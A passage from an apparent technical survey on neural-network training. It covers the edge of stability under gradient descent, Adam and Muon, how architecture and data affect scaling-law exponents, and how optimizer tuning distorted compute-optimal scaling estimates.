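This comparison shows that a capable model does not need outlier coordinates, but it does not show that changing the optimizer alone removes them. It also suggests that switching to Muon may not remove them in practice, since nearly all Muon runs keep AdamW for the embeddings and most keep a separate normalization scale for each coordinate.

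Softmax attention also contributes to outlier activations. According to Qiu and colleagues, Bondarenko and colleagues found in 2023 that gated attention reduces outliers in BERT and image models. In Qiu and colleagues' own runs, gating reduced the largest activations by 91%, even though the optimizer was always AdamW. Attention heads may need an extreme feature to mark the sink, and Adam may make it easy to build one on a single coordinate. If so, either gating attention or replacing Adam would reduce the outliers. A two-by-two comparison of gates and optimizers would test this.

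### The limit for gradient descent

The value 2/η, near which the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss in any direction) levels off when gradient descent uses the full dataset, comes from a loss with a single weight and constant curvature h:

L(w) = ½hw²

The gradient is hw, so one step of gradient descent gives

w ← w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

The weight converges to the minimum if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires h < 2/η. At a learning rate η of 0.01, the curvature h must therefore be below 200. With a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so it jumps back and forth across the minimum and settles. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, and the jumps grow. With many weights, the same holds separately along each principal direction of the curvature, so the stability of training depends on the sharpest one.

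Unlike h in this example, a network's curvature changes during training. Cohen and colleagues found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that once the sharpness reaches the limit, the loss moves up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Damian and colleagues later explained why training does not diverge. As the jumps along the sharpest direction grow, the loss stops behaving like a quadratic, and its higher-order terms push the weights towards a region of lower curvature.

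### Adam's version of the limit

Adam divides each weight's step by √v, the square root of the running average of squared gradients, so the relevant curvature for a single weight is its second derivative h divided by √v. For a whole network, researchers rescale the matrix of second derivatives in the same way and take its largest eigenvalue, which is called the preconditioned sharpness.

Adam also replaces the gradient by a running average with constant β₁. On the one-weight loss, leaving out the division by √v, each new weight then depends on the two before it:

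w_(t+1) = (1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)h)·w_t − β₁·w_(t−1)

At the limit of stability the weight alternates between w and −w without growing or shrinking. Substituting −w, w and −w for the three weights gives

h = (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

For the usual β₁ of 0.9, this limit is 38/η, 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent. It is higher because averaging mostly cancels gradients that alternate in sign.

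Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) that preconditioned sharpness typically settles at this value in full-batch training. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising because v adapts. At a learning rate of 0.001, the limit on h/√v is 38,000, so a weight with √v = 0.001 can have a curvature h of up to 38. If √v doubles, so does the permitted curvature. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives the same condition and links violating it to sudden spikes in the loss.

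In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) account for weight decay λ by replacing 2/η in the formula with 2/η − λ. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, this lowers the limit by only 0.005%. When they trained small GPT-style models on web text with AdamW, preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate decayed.

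Computing this quantity takes too much computation for large models, so Kalra and colleagues used a substitute called critical sharpness. They searched for the smallest learning rate η_c at which the next step would increase the loss, and defined critical sharpness as 2/η_c. The search takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In the small models, critical sharpness followed a similar course to preconditioned sharpness but stayed somewhat below the limit. It also rose during training in public checkpoints of OLMo-2, including the 7-billion-parameter model. Cai and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained with SGD and Adam and found that signs of the edge of stability were common but not universal.

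### Small batches

With small batches, the ordinary sharpness no longer settles at 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, trained image classifiers with SGD and found that it leveled off lower, and lower still for smaller batches. They looked for another quantity that does settle there. Each batch B has its own loss, with gradient g_B and matrix of second derivatives H_B. They defined

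batch sharpness = average of (g_Bᵀ H_B g_B) / average of ‖g_B‖²

In SGD, the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of the step rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there. This held across a range of batch sizes, learning rates and architectures.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports the same pattern, but the difference between the two measures is less clear in its results. The limit was 200. At a batch size of 100, batch sharpness was about 183 and ordinary sharpness was about 200, compared with 208 for full-batch training. In that run, ordinary sharpness was closer to the limit than batch sharpness, the measure meant to replace it.

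Batch noise alone makes the loss fluctuate, so an unsteady loss is not evidence for either measure. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size mid-training. The fluctuations only grew if batch sharpness had not yet reached 2/η, but once it had, the same change made the loss shoot up before recovering. This is the best evidence that batch sharpness marks a real limit.

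### Muon's limit

Muon needs yet another measure of curvature. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalized sharpness as the largest curvature over all steps of size 1, where the measure of size depends on the optimizer. For gradient descent, size is ordinary length, so the definition reduces to the usual sharpness. For Muon, size is the largest singular value in any layer's update.

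When small image classifiers and a small transformer were trained on full batches with spectral descent, the core of Muon without momentum, generalized sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered near or slightly above it, while ordinary sharpness stayed far below. In the version closest to Muon, where the step does not shrink with the gradient, the sharpness was divided by the sum of the gradient's singular values before being compared with 2/η. Generalized sharpness is a maximum, and it could only be estimated by a search that can miss it.

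Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*. They treated Muon like Adam and rescaled the curvature by the matrix (MMᵀ)^(−1/2). With a momentum of 0.9, the expected limit on the rescaled sharpness is 3.8/η. In a small image classifier, the rescaled sharpness rose well above this limit, but training remained stable.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different measures and only the second included momentum. Čović and colleagues suspect that Muon's updates are poorly aligned with the sharpest directions. Another possible reason is that their calculation holds the rescaling fixed. This is a fair approximation for Adam, because its running average v changes slowly, but Muon recomputes its rescaling on every step. Islamov and colleagues found that the Adam-style limit also fails for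 RMSprop, a relative of Adam, when its running average has a short memory.

There may also be more than one stability limit. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) prove in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* that, for measures of size other than ordinary length and its stretched versions, training on a quadratic can remain stable from some starting points even when generalized sharpness exceeds 2/η. In one example with two weights, training still reached the minimum from about a third of the starting directions. The theorems assume a smoother measure of size than Muon's, so they only suggest what might happen with Muon.

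Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, moved the question to language models with up to 1 billion parameters, mostly using Muon without momentum. They derived a formula for the expected change in the loss on one step:

expected change = ½η²‖G‖·(s − 2ρ/η)

Here ‖G‖ is the sum of the gradient's singular values, s is the average curvature along Muon's steps, divided by ‖G‖, and ρ is the share of the possible descent that remains despite the noise in the batch. The loss is steady when s = 2ρ/η. At a learning rate of 0.02, this threshold is 25 when ρ = 0.25, compared with 100 when there is no noise (ρ = 1).

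Chen and colleagues found that s stayed near 2ρ/η in models with 130 million parameters, at all four learning rates they tried, and again at 1 billion parameters. This is less surprising than it looks, because they prove under mild assumptions that s must eventually come close to this boundary, since the loss cannot keep falling by large amounts. Their finding that generalized sharpness, a larger quantity, approached the full 2/η in the 130-million-parameter models is more informative, because the formula does not require this when batches are noisy.

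Muon's updates also did not reverse direction as they do in the one-weight example, where each step of gradient descent at the limit exactly reverses the one before, giving a cosine of −1 between successive steps. Successive Muon updates were almost perpendicular, with median cosines between −0.05 and −0.03. With a momentum of 0.95, the median cosine was 0.71, so successive updates mostly pointed in similar directions while the loss stayed near balance.

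The limit also doesn't cap the useful learning rate. When the researchers doubled the learning rate partway through training, the expected change in the loss became positive, then returned to near zero within 1,000 updates. After the usual decay, the model reached a lower loss than one that had kept the original rate.

### Why two patterns disappear and one changes form

Attention sinks and outlier coordinates depend on particular components of the design, but the functions they serve survive when those components change. In a model with a gate, a head still needs to do nothing at some positions, but it no longer needs a sink to do so. A model can likewise store the same information without concentrating it on a few coordinates.

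The edge of stability has a more general cause. Any optimizer that takes steps of finite size will overshoot if the curvature is too high, and changing the optimizer only changes how to measure that curvature. Some limit on curvature is therefore close to mathematically necessary, but the tendency of networks to keep moving towards it is an empirical regularity that could fail. For instance, with a small enough learning rate, training can end before the curvature reaches the limit.

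The restated laws differ in how much they predict. Adam's boundary of 38/η depends only on β₁ and the learning rate, so it can be calculated before training starts. Muon's boundary of 2ρ/η includes a factor, ρ, that researchers have to measure during the run. Judged by how few free parameters it needs and how well it predicts, the law has survived the change to full-batch Adam better than the change to Muon.

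## Do architecture and data change scaling exponents?

In the most careful comparisons, changes within the transformer family have shifted the compute exponent by about 5%, whereas the move from recurrent networks to transformers seems to have raised it by about 40%. Switching between similar web corpora barely changes the exponent, but deliberately pruning or mixing the data can change it more. According to a recent theory, the exponents are fixed for all current language models, but its fits are too coarse for a 5% change to contradict it.

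### Why a small change in the exponent matters

For models that divide their compute well between size and data, researchers often write the scaling law in terms of compute alone:

L = A/C^γ + E

C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and E is the same floor as in the Chinchilla law. The reducible loss is the part of the loss above E. If γ is 1/6, using ten times the compute leaves 10^(−1/6), or 68%, of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute.

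Lowering the coefficient A by 10% lowers the reducible loss by 10% at every scale. When the exponent γ is 1/6, this has the same effect as using 1.9 times as much compute. The benefit of a larger exponent grows with compute. Raising γ by 10% from 1/6 lowers the reducible loss by 4% after a tenfold increase in compute, but by 17% after a 100,000-fold increase.

The compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute one method needs than another to reach the same loss, makes the difference visible. Suppose two methods with exponents γ₁ and γ₂ and the same E perform equally at some budget. After the first method's compute has grown by a factor r, the multiplier is

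r^(1 − γ₁/γ₂)

A multiplier that stays flat across budgets therefore indicates a better coefficient, and one that keeps rising indicates a better exponent.

### Exponents inherited from the data

Most theories trace the exponent to the training data. Text contains a few very common features and many rare ones. Suppose the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, with a greater than 1. A model that has learned only the m most common features still makes errors on the rest, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/m^(a−1), so the loss falls with exponent a − 1 as m grows. Doubling m reduces the loss to 71% of its previous value if a is 1.5, and to half if a is 2.

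*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reproduced this in a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list. When the network gave each learned feature its own perpendicular direction and ignored the rest, the fitted exponent was close to a − 1. The loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

On this view, text from another domain could have a different exponent. In some versions of the theory, the exponent also depends on the architecture, for example on the number of layers. Liu and Gore (2026) favor a different explanation. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, they cite a prediction, based on the statistics of language, that the exponent for dataset size is between 0.14 and 0.19. They say this prediction matches early training, but the loss later falls faster, with an exponent around one-third.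 The original Chinchilla paper reported 0.28.

### Three mechanisms that would fix the exponents

Liu and Gore propose that generic features of language models fix the exponents for training time, width and depth. Data and architecture would then mostly change the coefficients. They call this hypothesis neural scaling universality.

The argument for training time concerns softmax. The next token in a text is often nearly certain, and a model can express such confidence only with large logits (output scores). Let b be their typical size. Once b is large, the model is unsure mainly in cases where the two highest logits are nearly tied. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/b, and so is the loss. The gradient with respect to b is then proportional to 1/b², which gives

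L ∝ 1/b

db/dτ ∝ 1/b²

where τ is training time with each step weighted by its learning rate. Solving the second equation gives b³ ∝ τ, so b grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as 1/τ^(1/3). Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as long.

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this law and tests it on a one-layer network trained to imitate another. With Adam at the best learning rate, the loss followed the one-third law, and the logits grew with an exponent of 0.38. When the target probabilities were nearly flat, the loss fell roughly exponentially instead. The law therefore holds only while the logits are large but still far from their final size.

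The derivation does not explain some runs with weight decay. In these runs, the loss still followed the one-third law, but the logits hardly grew, so the growth of b cannot have been the cause. The researchers suggest that the weights were rotating towards the right directions instead. Since the standard recipe includes weight decay, the simple derivation may not describe ordinary training even if its exponent is right.

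The argument for width is based on superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A model of width m has room for only m perpendicular directions, but language models represent many more features than that, so the features overlap and interfere. The resulting error is proportional to the squared overlap, which averages 1/m for random directions, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss.

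In the small compression network, strong superposition gave an exponent near 1 for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the frequencies fell steeply, however, the exponent was roughly 2(a − 1), so it depended on the data again. Changing the weight decay switched the network between weak and strong superposition, so in this model a training setting determined whether the exponent came from the data.

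The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the same researchers fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 to open-weight language models. It accepts the result as support for their account of the output layer, but cautions that the result does not identify what causes the loss to scale throughout the network.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that loss falls with depth because most layers make similar small corrections, whose errors average out. The average of ℓ independent errors has 1/ℓ of the variance of a single error, so with ℓ layers the loss falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead approximated a smooth path in ever smaller steps, the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³. The paper finds roughly 1/ℓ in language models, but it cannot rule out other mechanisms with the same result and does not explain why the layers behave alike. *Emergent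 Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) looks for an explanation in attention, and notes that a rival theory of simplified, linear attention links the depth exponent to a power law in the data.

### From width and depth to compute

Liu and Gore add the three terms together. In a single pass over the data with a fixed batch size and learning rate, training time is proportional to the number of tokens D, so

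L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + E

A transformer with width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ weights. Minimizing the width and depth terms for a given N gives the best shape:

m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

For the Chinchilla models, with fitted coefficients of 381 and 2.98, the best width is about 64 times the depth. Since this ratio does not depend on N, a larger model should keep the same proportions. N then grows as m³, and both terms shrink as 1/N^(1/3):

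L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_N/N^(1/3) + E

Training takes about 6ND FLOPs. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when the two terms are equal, so N and D both grow as C^(1/2). Each term then shrinks as 1/C^(1/6). With 100 times the compute, a developer would train a model ten times larger on ten times as many tokens, and 46% of the reducible loss would remain.

### How well the predicted exponents fit

In their main fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients and E. The curves match the data well, but other exponents might fit as well or better. So they also let the exponents vary in fits to the Pythia models, reconstructed Chinchilla results, and Farseer, a set of models from a 2025 scaling study.

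| Models | Quantity scaled | Predicted exponent | Exponent fitted freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (4 models) | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla (235 points) | Dataset size | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer (324 points) | Dataset size | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Model size | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

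The results for training time and dataset size support the theory best. The width exponent is about two standard errors below its prediction, and the Farseer exponent for model size is about three standard errors below. The depth estimate is too uncertain to confirm much, although it rules out an exponent of 3.

Liu and Gore call these results broadly consistent with the theory, and for many purposes they are. But Farseer's two free exponents imply a compute exponent of 0.161 instead of 0.167, a difference that amounts to a factor of 1.4 over a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

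They also left out runs with little training data or a high loss, where they do not expect the law to hold yet. This removed 10 of 245 Chinchilla points and 80 of 404 Farseer points. They chose how many to remove by minimizing the uncertainty in the coefficients with the exponents already fixed, which may favor the predicted exponents.

Liu and Gore want researchers to study the coefficients next, but these are less certain than their error bars suggest. For Chinchilla, the width and depth fits imply a size coefficient c_N of 327 ± 4, but a direct fit gives 374 ± 2. Part of the gap could arise because the models' shapes are not exactly optimal and because the formula N = 12m²ℓ leaves out the embeddings.

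The theory does well on one part of the standard set out at the start, since it has fewer free parameters than an ordinary fit. But Liu and Gore did not use it to predict runs left out of the fit. All three sets of models are transformers trained on natural text, so their agreement cannot show whether softmax or something common to all natural text fixes the exponent.

### Growing a model during training

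Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the architecture across a range of budgets in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. For each architecture, they separately tuned the hyperparameters, the token-to-parameter ratio and the learning-rate scaling rule.

Their networks have an opening group of layers, a core and a closing group. The core can run several times, either with the same weights or with separate weights for each pass. In the most efficient version, the core runs twice at first. Partway through training, the researchers copy the trained core so that it runs four times, and then train the copies separately. Before each pass and before the closing group, a boundary operator changes the internal state h:

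h ← Norm(h) + αe

Norm is a normalization step, e is the output of the opening group, and α is a constant. The table shows how many times more compute a standard transformer needed to reach the same loss on FineWeb, a corpus of web text.

| Change to the standard transformer | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| More layers for a given width | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
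| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and two core passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, growing to four passes during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The multiplier from extra layers stayed flat, so they improved only the coefficient. The multipliers from the boundary operator and from growth both rose. Growth alone accounts for a modest part of the 1.55. Its multiplier over the same design without growth rose from 1.09 to 1.16.

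Chen and colleagues then trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a version of the corpus filtered for educational text. The run used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, eight times the largest budget in the fit, and its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. At this budget the fitted curves give a multiplier of 1.8, and the researchers project 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs, about the budget of a modern pretraining run.

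This tests the grown model's curve, but they trained no standard transformer at that budget, so the multiplier of 1.8 depends on an extrapolated curve for the standard model. It also corresponds to a loss gap of only 0.07 if the reducible loss is about 1, so a forecast error of 0.03 is not negligible. The projection of 2.7 assumes that both curves hold for another four orders of magnitude.

Chen and colleagues suggest that standard transformers waste a larger share of their depth as they scale. The residual stream gets larger from layer to layer, so later layers change it proportionally less. Models with larger budgets are deeper and would therefore waste more. Among their largest models, the prediction of a standard 24-layer network had nearly stopped changing by layer 20, while that of a network of the same depth with the boundary operator kept changing until the end. When they made models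 wider without making them deeper, the operator's advantage no longer grew with scale, as this explanation predicts.

The advantage also stopped growing when they trained the boundary-operator model with hyperparameters tuned for the standard transformer. A researcher who reused those settings would have concluded that the operator improves only the coefficient.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

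In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modeling before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries information forward in a state of fixed size. They also trained a transformer with the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning rate schedule of early models. The table lists their compute exponents beside those of Chen and colleagues. The last column shows how much the multiplier would grow over a 100,000-fold increase in compute if the exponents held.

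| Comparison | Exponents | Rise | Growth of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer | 0.067 to 0.093 | 39% | 25-fold |
| Older to modern transformer | 0.089 to 0.093 | 4% | 1.6-fold |
| Standard to grown transformer, FineWeb | 0.1113 to 0.1168 | 5% | 1.7-fold |
| Standard to grown transformer, FineWeb-Edu | 0.1095 to 0.1146 | 5% | 1.7-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues regard the difference between old and modern transformers as very small, while Chen and colleagues call a relative difference of nearly the same size a change in the exponent. Both descriptions are defensible, because a 4% or 5% rise in the exponent hardly matters over a tenfold increase in compute but is worth having over five orders of magnitude.

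The gap between LSTMs and transformers is much larger, but it was measured on very small models. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and in the smallest, with a width of 32, nearly all the parameters are in the embedding table. The largest run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs by the usual estimate of 6ND, and the fits start at 10^16, so the exponents are fitted over little more than one order of magnitude of compute.

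The transformers and LSTMs in this comparison also differ in more than attention. Gundlach and colleagues scaled up the transformers in width and depth but kept the LSTMs at one layer. They also tested two-layer LSTMs, which had a higher loss and a lower exponent. They backpropagated through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTMs, while the transformers trained on sequences of 128. They acknowledge that a better training method for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

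Extrapolation magnifies these uncertainties. For a typical large model of 2023, trained on 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and all the innovations they considered together reduced it by a factor of 3,360. When they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total reduction factor ranged from 485 to 35,860.

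Mixture-of-experts models may be an intermediate case. Gundlach and colleagues assume that these models save a constant factor of two, but Chen and colleagues cite scaling laws by Krajewski and colleagues (2024) in which the models' advantage over dense transformers grows with compute.

### Does the training data change the slope?

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, conclude that data matters far more than architecture, but for a different kind of scaling law. They took over 6,000 checkpoints of Llama, GPT and Mamba models and plotted each model's loss on one dataset, x, against its loss on another, y. The points followed

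L_y − E_y = K·(L_x − E_x)^κ

Changing the training data substantially shifted the curve relating validation loss to test loss, while replacing a transformer with Mamba, a state-space model, hardly moved it. For example, 421-million-parameter Mamba models had almost the same average validation loss after training on FineWeb-Edu (3.63) and on C4, another web corpus (3.61), but their average losses on test questions were 3.88 and 4.75, respectively. Llama transformers of about the same size had test losses of 4.04 and 4.78.

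Compute does not appear in this formula, so κ is not a compute exponent. If the reducible loss on x is A/C^γ, then the reducible loss on y is

L_y − E_y = K·A^κ/C^(κγ)

κ is therefore the ratio of two compute exponents. Two architectures can have the same K and κ but different values of γ, in which case they move along the same curve at different speeds. The small effect of architecture here is thus compatible with the results of Chen and Gundlach. Nor does a shift between datasets show that data changes γ, since a different K or a different floor would also move the curve.

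Growing a model during training may be an exception even to this rule. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention work by Saunshi and colleagues in which gradually deepening a model changed how perplexity translated into accuracy on other tasks. Chen and colleagues also found that grown models scored slightly higher on benchmarks than standard models with the same loss.

Chen and colleagues' experiments on two corpora give a more direct estimate of how data affects the compute exponent. Moving from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu lowered the exponent by about 2% for both architectures, less than half the effect of changing the architecture. But FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb, so the change in data was mild.

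Scaling laws for mixed data do not settle whether the data mixture changes the exponents. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes one law in which the mixture changes only the loss floor E, and another in which it also changes the coefficients and exponents.

*When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) analyzes a regression model in which mixing datasets steepens the slope only if they differ enough in how quickly the importance of their features declines, the property that sets the exponent in the older theories. The paper also tests an 81.5-million-parameter language model, with text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange as the target. Mixing in code, web pages, books and other text made the loss on the target fall more steeply, but mixing in data that was itself mostly from StackExchange did not. These results agree with the theory,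 but they cover a single model size and only a fivefold range of target data, from 4 to 20 million tokens.

Pruning the dataset can have a more drastic effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues, who found that error can fall exponentially with dataset size, instead of as a power law, if the examples to remove are chosen well. As a random sample grows, more and more of the new examples repeat what the network has already learned, whereas a well-pruned set contains mostly informative ones. Gundlach and colleagues add that differences between datasets are usually moderate in practice, citing a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency.

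Pruning and mixing experiments are strong evidence that data can affect the scaling exponent. They are weaker evidence against Liu and Gore's narrower claim, which concerns large models trained on ordinary text.

### Do fixed and changeable exponents conflict?

The 5% change that Chen and colleagues report is too small to contradict Liu and Gore's fits, in which the free exponents missed their predicted values by up to 13%. Chen and colleagues could detect such a small change because they compared architectures on the same data, used the same floor E, and tuned each architecture separately.

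The larger discrepancy is between the absolute values. Liu and Gore predict a compute exponent of 0.167, while Chen and colleagues found 0.111 for standard transformers and Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093. Part of this gap could come from the value assumed for E, the loss floor. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.7 when compute increases tenfold, a floor of 1.5 gives an exponent of 0.10 and a floor of 2.0 gives 0.15. Gundlach and colleagues found that their own exponents depended little on the floor, as expected for small models whose losses are far above it. Their models may instead be too small for the predicted law to apply yet.

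Both groups could be right. Growth raised the exponent from 0.111 to 0.117, which is closer to one-sixth but still below it. Models that use their depth better may approach the predicted behavior sooner. The multiplier would then eventually level off, and the projection of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs would be too high. The measurements span only two orders of magnitude, which is not enough to distinguish this from a lasting change in the exponent.

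Replacing an LSTM with a transformer is a deeper change. Liu and Gore's hypothesis allows the two to have different exponents, because other kinds of network may belong to other classes with their own exponents. But if every architecture with a different exponent counts as a new class, no result can refute the hypothesis.

Liu and Gore expect looped transformers, mixtures of experts and a modified form of residual connection to change only the coefficients, as long as the three mechanisms still operate. The boundary operator and growth closely resemble these designs. If their multipliers kept rising at much larger budgets, with the standard transformer trained and tuned at the same budgets, either the exponents would not be fixed or the mechanisms would be more fragile than Liu and Gore suppose.

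## Do the optimizer and its tuning change scaling exponents?

Poor tuning can greatly change a fitted exponent, and it contributed to a well-known error about how big language models should be. It is less clear whether the optimizer itself changes the exponent. In language models, Muon and similar optimizers seem to improve mainly the coefficient, although slightly different exponents would also fit the data, and a version of AdamW whose memory lengthens during training may have changed the exponent slightly. In simplified regression models, the optimizer can change the exponent much more.

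### How poor settings distorted an exponent

The error concerned the best model size N* for a compute budget C:

N* ∝ C^a

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated a, the exponent relating the best model size to compute, at 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size. The Chinchilla study estimated it at 0.50 in 2022. With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 means using a model 5.4 times larger and 1.9 times as much data, while 0.50 means increasing both by a factor of 3.2. Kaplan and colleagues' rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which were too large for their training data by the Chinchilla estimate.

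*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the higher exponent and then corrected the settings step by step. It used over 900 runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters on two web datasets.

| Settings | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to those of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer included in model size | 0.70 | 0.71 |
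| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β₂ tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first correction is to count the output layer. Leaving it out underestimates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore seem smaller and seem to need less compute than they do, and the best size appears to grow faster than it does.

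The second concerns warmup, which lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. To get past it, small models had to train on more data than they needed. Once a model was past warmup, the optimal amount of data grew slowly with compute, so it seemed best to use most of the extra compute for a larger model.

Tuning mattered because the fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens left the best small models with only a few hundred updates. Smaller batches allowed more updates but made the squared gradients noisier, so AdamW needed a larger β₂ to average them over more steps. When Porian and colleagues applied the tuned settings without the first two corrections, the exponent on RefinedWeb fell from 0.84 to 0.72, so the effect of tuning does not depend much on the order of the steps. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning rate decay affected the exponent, but it made little difference.

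Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. They rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of non-embedding parameters, over the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings. This explanation leaves less of the discrepancy to attribute to warmup and tuning, partly because they compare their exponent with the corrected value of 0.73 rather than with 0.88. But tuning also affected their own runs, where using one learning rate for every model raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58.

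The exponent relating loss to compute differed as well. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057, while the Chinchilla fits imply 0.155 to 0.178. Much of this gap comes from the loss floor E, which Kaplan and colleagues left out. If the loss follows A/C^γ + E, a power law without a floor has a local exponent of

γ · (L − E)/L

With γ = 0.178 and 40% of the loss reducible, this gives 0.071. Pearce and Song got 0.066 to 0.069 when they fitted the simpler formula to data simulated from the Chinchilla law.

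Tuning can also distort this exponent. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small budgets but barely at large ones. Without these corrections, small models do worse than they should, so the loss appears to fall too steeply as the budget grows. Settings that suit only small models make it appear to fall too slowly. Researchers comparing the exponents of two optimizers therefore have to tune both well at every size.

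### Separate fits for five optimizers

Volkova and colleagues compared AdamW and Muon with Scion, which, like Muon, orthogonalizes its updates, and with Shampoo and SOAP, which rescale each matrix update using statistics of past gradients. In over 250 runs, they trained OLMo and Llama models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

All five constants of the Chinchilla law were first fitted separately for each optimizer. The table applies two of these fits to a model with 500 million parameters (N) trained on 50 billion tokens (D).

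| Part of the loss | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Finite model | 4,966/N^0.49 = 0.27 | 1,148/N^0.40 = 0.38 |
| Finite data | 1,084/D^0.38 = 0.09 | 110/D^0.27 = 0.14 |
| Floor E | 2.11 | 1.90 |
| Total | 2.47 | 2.42 |

Taken literally, these fits mean that AdamW's reducible loss shrinks faster with scale, but towards a floor 0.21 higher than Muon's. The gap between the floors is hard to believe, because the floor should depend on the text, not the optimizer.

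The constants can compensate for one another. At 500 million parameters, raising α from 0.40 to 0.49 makes the first term six times smaller, and making A six times larger cancels the change. The two curves look much alike over a limited range of sizes. Between 50 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the predicted loss falls by 0.68 in AdamW's fit and by 0.71 in Muon's, despite the different exponents. A higher floor can also offset part of a steeper fall.

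Volkova and colleagues refitted each law with one run left out at a time. Across these refits, AdamW's A was 4,966 ± 4,612 and Shampoo's B was 96 ± 973. The exponents varied less, at 0.49 ± 0.03 for AdamW and 0.40 ± 0.01 for Muon. These spreads measure only how much the fit changes when one run is missing. To convert them to standard errors, the usual method is to multiply by √(m − 1), where m is the number of runs. With 16 runs, AdamW's α would be 0.49 ± 0.12, and the difference from Muon would not be significant.

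Scaling-law fits are more reliable when the runs cover several ratios of tokens to parameters. If every run had the same ratio, the law's parameter term and token term would both be powers of the parameter count N, and their effects would be hard to separate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that Chinchilla laws fitted with too little variety in this ratio explained, on average, 78% of the variance at other ratios, while the formula of Kaplan and colleagues explained 50%.

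### What a shared exponent assumes

Volkova and colleagues' proposed shared law avoids these trade-offs because each optimizer has only two constants of its own, ρ_N for model size and ρ_D for data. The table lists these constants relative to AdamW.

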